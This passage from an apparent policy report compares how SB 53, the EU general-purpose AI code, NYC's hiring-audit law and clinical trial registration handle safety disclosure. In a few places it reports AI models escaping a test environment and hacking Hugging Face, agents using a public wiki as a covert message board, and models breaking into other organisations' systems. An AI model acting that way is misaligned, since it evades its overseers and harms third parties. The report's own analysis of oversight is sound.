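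A second table in the framework gives some support to OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. Its row on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. The literal wording covers every High model, including earlier ones that OpenAI had rated High only in biology, but the requirement's place in that row could also mean that it covers only High models with long-range autonomy.

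Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, but it admitted in the system card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding" for measuring this. It relied on expert judgement and substitute tests, such as the coding benchmark TerminalBench. The evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's AI testing centre saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of the ability to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, an ability quite close to what the framework means by long-range autonomy.

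OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but it handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but when it couldn't properly measure the model's autonomy, it assumed the model fell short. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have applied the same caution to both.

OpenAI would also struggle to argue that it had met the disputed standard. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report on internal deployment.

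Good faith might not be a full defence. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, but not the separate duty to follow the framework. An honest misreading of the framework could still be a violation, though perhaps one with a smaller penalty.

The Attorney General would also have to establish which document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the law's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, whose definition of loss of control closely follows SB 53's wording.

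The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a lawsuit, a penalty or a finding that OpenAI complied.

OpenAI's position has changed, mainly because of a later incident. In July 2026 two models it was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to disclose this. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach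 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's own disclosures supplied much of the evidence for the accusation in February. SB 53 didn't clearly require the company to publish the note about ambiguity, the lack of good autonomy tests or the weakness of its monitoring. OpenAI could have published only a one-paragraph summary of the cyber assessment and the names of the outside evaluators. The Midas Project could still have compared the High rating with the framework, but it would have had much less evidence about what OpenAI had done.

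### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but in his view the law is also flawed because it punishes companies for making good commitments and for being honest about missing them.

Suppose Company A promises that before staff use a highly capable hacking model across the company, it will install monitoring that can stop a harmful action before it happens. Company B promises only to "apply safeguards that we judge appropriate to internal use". Both then use similar models with monitoring that only reviews actions afterwards. Company A has violated its framework and could owe $1 million, while Company B has probably done nothing unlawful. Company A's lawyers are therefore likely to suggest wording as vague as Company B's for next year.

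SB 53 requires every large developer to address the same ten topics, including internal use, so a company can't avoid that subject. But the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, and Company B's sentence arguably does that. The phrase "in specific detail" in the July 2025 bill would have made the requirement harder to meet with a sentence like that, but it isn't in the final law.

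A better reply is that Company A can't weaken its promise in secret. It would have to publish and justify the new wording, and journalists could compare the two versions. But the 30-day deadline weakens this protection, because a company could change a promise the day before a launch and publish the change four weeks after the launch. Calvin pointed out that OpenAI could have avoided much of the February dispute by amending its framework before release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

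Mowshowitz also argues that the fines are too small to matter, since no company would delay a major model by even a day to avoid a fine of a few million dollars. But if so, the fines also give companies little reason to weaken their promises. Companies may care more about the embarrassment of appearing to break the law, which would encourage them both to keep their promises and to write vaguer ones.

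The objection is right about the direction of the incentive, but nobody seems to have measured how strong it is. Researchers could count the commitments in each company's framework that are specific enough to break, before and after January 2026. OpenAI's next framework will be an early test. If it sets a measurable threshold for long-range autonomy and specifies what happens when a model reaches it, the dispute will have made the promise clearer. A framework that refers only to "appropriate" safeguards would give the law's critics a good example.

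The obvious remedy is for the state to set a minimum level of detail that Company B's sentence would not meet. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. The report defends letting companies design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. The checking is currently the weaker part, and the report recommends strengthening California's capacity for evaluation and assessment.

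### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law and bills in other states also rely on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests. The public wouldn't necessarily have seen these records, but an investigator could have used them to check a company's claims. SB 53 has no equivalent, because its five-year retention rule covers only information that a company has redacted.

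Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's overall, but New Yorkers will probably get much the same kind of evaluation summary as Californians.

The main federal proposals of 2026 emphasize access more than publication. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require leading companies to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has called for evaluators with "employee-like access". Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed a US-led standards body, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed setting one up to test models before release.

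Embedded evaluators could see the prompts, failed tests and unreleased versions that a company can leave out of an SB 53 summary. How much the public learns would depend on what the evaluators may publish, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic showed that deep access can come with heavy redactions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix the problems. Without these, she warned, the testing could become a "checkbox exercise".

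### General law on deceptive claims

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with a framework. Consumer protection law also covers ordinary safety claims, such as "30% fewer harmful answers", and applies to companies of any size. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes Florida's suit against OpenAI as a deceptive practices case, so Florida doesn't have to show a catastrophic risk, such as a risk of 50 deaths.

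The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies shows how this works for an AI product. Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to schools and other venues and advertised that they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported. In one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy or test results, and it allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

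The case resembles a dispute over a refusal rate or a virology score, because the FTC compared a specific claim with the evidence for it. But the FTC could also point to a real failure. If a company wrongly claims its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, no such obvious counterexample may appear until after a disaster, if ever, so an investigator would have to work from the company's internal tests.

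Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, but investors can sue for their losses under securities law. A company that sells shares may not mislead investors about material facts, including through omissions that make its other statements misleading. Securities law could matter if a company tells investors that its safety controls are effective while its own staff have evidence that they aren't.

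However, neither consumer law nor securities law generally requires a company to publish its safety tests. A company that made no safety claims would face little legal risk under the FTC's approach in the Evolv case. SB 53 requires large developers to make at least some claims about catastrophic risk, which regulators and courts can then check.

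## The EU code of practice: reporting to a regulator

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report far more detail about their safety tests than California's SB 53 requires, but most of it goes to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The companies report their methods, elicitation and results to the office, but they can limit what they publish to a short summary, and in some cases they can publish nothing. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law in August 2026, and outsiders can't yet see any effect on how companies test their models.

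### How the code relates to the law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Article 55 of the act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure.

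The code explains how a company can fulfil these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the act by following the code, while other companies must do so another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that, for signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code.

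Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, covers safety evaluations. In September 2026 the Commission's list named 21 companies that had signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign in 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). It was still missing from the list, as were DeepSeek and Alibaba. The chapter won't apply to every signatory, only to those that have models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that there would be only 5 to 15 such companies.

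### What the AI Office receives

Before releasing such a model, a signatory must write a "Safety and Security Model Report" for the AI Office. The table summarises what the Model Report must contain, according to the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Subject | Required content |
|---|---|
| Methods | How the company ran each relevant evaluation, what the tasks were and how it scored them |
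| Elicitation | How it drew out the model's abilities, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the fully elicited model |
| Results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with comparisons across model versions, test settings and any human baselines, plus at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation |
| Uncertainty | Uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and the safety margin the company allowed |
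| Limitations | The limits of its safeguards |
| Outside evaluators | Their access and resources, their available reports and why the company chose them, or why none took part |
| Reasons for release | A detailed justification for accepting the risk, the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision |

The company can redact this information only where national security law requires it, not for commercial reasons. However, existing confidentiality agreements can limit what it has to include from outside evaluators' reports. A company with a restrictive contract could therefore leave out an unfavourable report, though the AI Office would still learn what access the evaluator had.

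The conditions that would undermine the company's justification are close to STREAM's falsification conditions, which none of the three company reports from 2025 described. The requirements on uncertainty are weaker. The chapter mentions statistical significance and keeping test questions out of training data, but only as examples of how a company might show that its tests are valid. It doesn't explicitly require the report to include a confidence interval or the results of a contamination check, and the overall risk estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate".

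Unlike STREAM, the chapter also sets standards for the tests themselves. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. Testers must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They must also have enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip this if they searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks. The chapter defines "independent" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. On a strict reading, even METR's free access to companies' models could count as dependence.

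### Deadlines and updates

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for release and any major changes in the risk landscape, but it need not include the evaluation results. The AI Office may therefore have a company's justification without the evaluation results for up to three weeks after a launch.

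A company must update the report if something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident, a new capability or a better test. If the company's own change to the model calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe. Each update must include a log of what changed and why, and the AI Office must receive the update within five business days of its approval.

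### What the public sees

The duty to publish is much looser. Signatories must publish summaries of their EU reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but the summary must still include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards. The chapter sets no deadline for publishing the summary and doesn't require one for a model that counts as similarly safe.

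In the hypothetical virology test from the section on STREAM, the released model scored 61%, a copy that didn't refuse scored up to 78%, and virologists averaged 66%. The company based its decision to release the model mainly on a separate laboratory study.

| Detail | EU report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| The task and scoring method | Required | Optional |
| The 61% and 78% scores | Required | Optional, if it describes the overall result |
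| The experts' 66% | Required | Optional |
| Five random questions with the model's answers | Required | Optional |
| The laboratory study and its role in the decision | Required | Optional |
| The filters and refusal training | Required, with their limits | A high-level description |
| The two safety staff who disagreed | Not explicitly required | Optional |

The company could therefore publish something like this: "We tested the model's knowledge of virology and concluded that it does not significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. Refusal training and content filters reduce the risk further." A reader couldn't tell that the model had beaten the experts under the best conditions. The AI Office could see that immediately and ask why the company trusted the laboratory study more.

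The five samples would help the AI Office only a little. If 20 of the 200 questions were faulty, five random ones would include at least one of them about 41% of the time, compared with 89% for the 20-question sample discussed earlier. The code lets the AI Office ask for a "sufficiently large" number of samples, but the company draws them, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random.

### The case for telling only the regulator

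The AI Office can receive details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how to stop the model refusing questions about growing viruses. It needs these details to judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

Companies may also be more candid with a regulator than in public. Anthropic worried that the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment would help competitors, but this worry applies much less to a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality. A company might also admit to the AI Office that its staff disagreed about a release, but leave this out of a document that journalists and opposing lawyers will read. This is plausible, but nobody outside the AI Office can compare the two sets of documents to check.

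The Commission, through its AI Office, can also require documents and access to a model, and can fine a company that refuses, whereas METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. If a company describes its elicitation in one line, the regulator can demand the prompts, which members of the public cannot do.

### The case against

Outside scientists can't see the test, so they can't repeat it. If the virology questions contain errors that the AI Office's staff miss, no outside virologist can catch them.

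The chapter partly answers this objection. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of their findings. An outside virologist could therefore run a different test on the same model and publish the score. But the company selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes, and the evaluators have no right to the original questions.

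The AI Office may also have too few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 the experts who led the chapter's drafting had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the act. If ten companies each sent two full reports a year, the 36 staff would have 20 to read. That may be too many, given that METR spent 11 weeks gathering evidence from Anthropic alone. The staff also have to handle incidents, complaints and requests for information.

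The objection most relevant to safety-washing is that the public can't check an advertisement against a confidential report. If the company tells customers that its model "performs below expert level in virology", the AI Office will know about the 78% score that casts doubt on the claim, but customers, journalists and rival companies won't. The AI Office could press the company to correct the claim, but nothing in the chapter requires the office to tell the public whether a summary fairly reflects the full report. SB 53 at least requires companies that also release their models in California to publish a summary on release day.

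The same problem arose when OpenAI reported an incident in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed on 7 September 2026 that it had received the report, but a spokesman wouldn't say when, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about this one for weeks before confirming it publicly. The public can't tell whether the report was late, although the Commission can.

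The AI Office could answer much of this objection without publishing anything dangerous. For each model, it could state whether the company's public summary matched the full report and whether the report arrived on time.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models or have others test them, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. Before giving such an order, it usually holds talks with the company. The company can offer commitments in these talks, and the Commission can then make them binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can also fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests.

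For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the Commission must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, a year longer than for newer models.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA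 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how they protect their models from theft and monitor their use. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It had already judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is modest evidence that the power to demand more information matters, because a reader who finds a public report inadequate has no such power.

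Legal experts dispute whether the act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment. The code is clearer, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so the act's scope matters a great deal for safety evaluations, most of which take place before release.

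In early December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not announced any fine or any finding that a company broke the AI Act's evaluation rules.

Public summaries are poor evidence of the code's effect, because a company could plausibly use its ordinary system card as the summary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published such documents before the code existed. The EU reports might show whether companies now test more thoroughly or explain their decisions better, but only the AI Office can read them.

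## New York City's audit disclosure law for hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit, but not to send them to a regulator, which is the reverse of the EU code. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. A few months later, researchers searched for audit reports from 391 employers and found 18. They couldn't tell whether any of the other 373 employers had broken the law.

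### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions. Under the law and its rules, an independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data and each group's size, selection rate and impact ratio.

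Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least 10 business days before using the tool, that they will use it and what it assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%), the most selected group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.436/0.517, or 0.84.

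A common rule of thumb in US employment law, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can lawfully keep using its tool if it publishes the figure. It could also truthfully advertise the tool as "independently audited for bias", although this would mislead almost everyone who read it.

The ratio can be misleading too. If a tool gives applicants scores, the auditor only has to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

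In a small group, one selection can change the impact ratio substantially. In the city's example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate.

An audit under Local Law 144 only has to cover sex, race and ethnicity. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved a system that automatically rejected older applicants, and such an audit could have missed that. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how they access a tool, what evidence they collect and how to interpret it.

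### What the researchers found

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to search like job applicants. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked everything the students found and had Consumer Reports email the employers to ask what the search had missed. The emails turned up two more audit reports.

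The final count was 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Eleven employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, the students found 14 reports and 12 notices.

These figures probably understate the number of notices, because employers may send them by email and the students didn't submit applications. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers such as restaurants and warehouses.

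Wright and colleagues give seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. Or it might have sent its notice by email, or posted its documents where nobody could find them.

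Some missing reports break the law and others are legal, but an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had published a report, but they couldn't calculate what share of covered employers this was, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. In medicine, public registers of clinical trials let researchers count the trials whose results are missing.

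### How employers decide whether they are covered

Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool as well as on what the software does.

Suppose two companies buy the same tool for scoring CVs. Company A gives the score 40% of the weight when it chooses whom to interview, and gives 30% each to work history and a written test. Company B gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Company A needs an audit every year and Company B doesn't, although a bad score could keep an applicant from getting an interview at either company. Company A could also avoid the law's requirements by changing its weights to match Company B's, perhaps only on paper.

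An employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Many of them may have been right, but no outsider can check. One employer published an audit report with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't the kind the law covers.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that employers have "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them. This is slightly overstated, because the rules set a test and the city could take an employer to court for misapplying it. But the city would first have to find out how the employer weighs its criteria. California's SB 53 leaves developers less room for judgement because it sets thresholds for computing power and revenue, though outsiders can't always verify a developer's figures.

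Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns data on job seekers into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would close the loophole. But, as they partly acknowledge, it would also remove the reason the present rule gives employers to rely less on these tools, because every user would need an audit.

### The legal risk of publishing a bad ratio

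An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 complies with Local Law 144 but also gives federal investigators and applicants' lawyers evidence for a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the city's law costs at most $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), and a federal or private lawsuit can cost much more. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise it not to publish the audit.

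The published results are consistent with companies doing this. Only nine of 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024) said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then not posted it. One employer had taken down a report with two results below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

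The published ratios can't be used to estimate how fair hiring tools in New York are. But this evidence doesn't prove that companies are hiding bad results. The auditors were speaking from experience and didn't supply a count, and employers with fairer tools may be more willing to order an audit.

Even an employer with a fair tool has some reason to worry. Suppose a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and the most selected group is large enough that its rate is almost exactly 50%. A group of 50 people would get a ratio below 0.8 about 6% of the time by chance. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one ratio below 0.8 is about 46%.

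One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects employers from liability for what they disclose. No federal body has offered one for audits under local laws. A broad safe harbour would probably get more reports published, but it could take away evidence from applicants a biased tool had rejected. A narrower version could protect employers only if they fixed the problem within a set time.

The federal part of this risk may have shrunk. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the rules on disparate impact. The agency enforces these federal rules, which cover practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. If fear of federal action was the main obstacle, a repeat of the 2023 search should find more reports with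 low ratios, though private lawsuits would still be a deterrent.

### How the city has enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was an odd choice to enforce the law. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce it (Mayuga, 2025). Mayuga also said that the agency had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

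In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the agency. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

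The agency had also examined 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it couldn't show how many others had hidden an audit or never ordered one.

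Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, report that the agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check whether companies renew their audits every year. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it probably had little chance of seeing any, because it mostly waits for complaints and the hotline loses them.

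Sources disagree about whether the agency can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to do so, whereas the Comptroller found that it can but rarely does. The law's text doesn't make enforcement depend on a complaint. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though it is describing the agency's powers in general. With a subpoena, the agency could obtain the weights that outsiders can't see.

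In 2026 the agency got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, and the mayor gave it more money, more staff and a research division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In May, a council member proposed an AI oversight office within the agency, with its own online complaint portal (Hoodline, 2026). WilmerHale now advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. This suggests that lawyers take the agency more seriously, but it doesn't show that more employers are publishing audits.

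### Two theories of mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. It works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, companies provide it properly, and ordinary people notice, understand and use it, even though they already face far more disclosures than they can read.

The audit reports appear to be hard for job applicants to find and use. Even trained students who had been told what to look for clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in searches that failed to find a document. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audit reports were, because company websites are full of privacy notices, diversity statements and other reports that look similar. None of the 13 distinct audit reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether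 to apply.

Experts got some use out of the few reports that employers published. Wright and colleagues used them to show how rare low ratios were, and the Comptroller's staff found possible violations in them. That is a reason to keep publishing such reports even if almost no applicants read them.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when the information becomes part of the routine decisions of the people who receive it and the organisations that provide it. One of their examples is the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat, and restaurants clean up because they expect diners to react.

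Local Law 144 meets almost none of these conditions for applicants. The ratio isn't in the job advertisement, there is no central website for comparing employers, and people who need a job may apply whatever the ratio is. Applicants who dislike the ratio also can't tell whether a human reviewer would treat them better, because nobody has to publish that ratio for human reviewers.

The theory has slightly more support on the employers' side. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help this way, by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. That is plausible, but one company is very little evidence, and its human reviewers may be more biased than the software was.

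The law hasn't fully tested either theory, because most of the relevant information probably never reached the public. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could be right that applicants would ignore it, but the law mostly failed before applicants could see it. To test the more optimistic theory, the city could require a random half of covered employers to print their tool's ratio in each job advertisement, beside the ratio for their human reviewers. Researchers could then see whether applicants or employers behaved differently.

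## Clinical trial registration and results reporting

Unlike New York's hiring law, medicine's disclosure rules come with a public register that lets outsiders work out whose results are missing, so researchers have been able to measure how well the rules work. Large heart-disease trials reported far fewer benefits once researchers registered them before publication, though registration may not be the only reason. The US law that requires sponsors to post their results has worked less well. By September 2019, sponsors had met the deadline for only 41% of the trials that were due, and the regulator had apparently never fined anyone.

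### Why medicine adopted these rules

A drug company that runs several trials can publish the favorable ones and withhold the rest. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes two cases prominent at the time. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a class of painkillers raised the risk of heart disease. Merck's Vioxx, one of these painkillers, left the market because of this risk.

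Researchers can also mislead readers with a trial they do publish. Most trials measure several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. One of these should be the primary outcome, the main effect the trial is designed to test. If researchers choose it after seeing the data, they can pick the one that makes the drug look best.

Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes. At the usual 5% significance level, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck (and the same chance of showing harm). The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. If the paper reports only that outcome, readers will think the drug works, even if every number in the paper is accurate.

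### Registration, results posting and checklists

Medicine uses three tools against these problems, and each leaves a gap.

| Tool | When it applies | What readers can learn | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Before the first participant enrols | That the trial exists, and what it set out to measure | A sponsor that never reports the results |
| Results posting | Within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome | The results, including unfavourable ones | A badly designed trial |
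| A reporting checklist such as CONSORT | When researchers write the paper | How they ran and analysed the trial | A trial that never becomes a paper |

A 1997 US law created the register, ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, a committee of leading medical journals has refused since 2005 to publish trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling participants. In 2007 Congress required sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to post certain results on the register too. But the detailed rules on which trials this covered took effect only in 2017, and the first results under them were due in January 2018.

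CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) dates from 1996 and is the closest medical equivalent of STREAM. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's remark that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done."

### Fewer benefits after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because scientists nearly always publish them, so unpublished results were unlikely to distort the comparison much.

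| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, not registered beforehand | Published in 2000 or later, registered beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that showed a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons.

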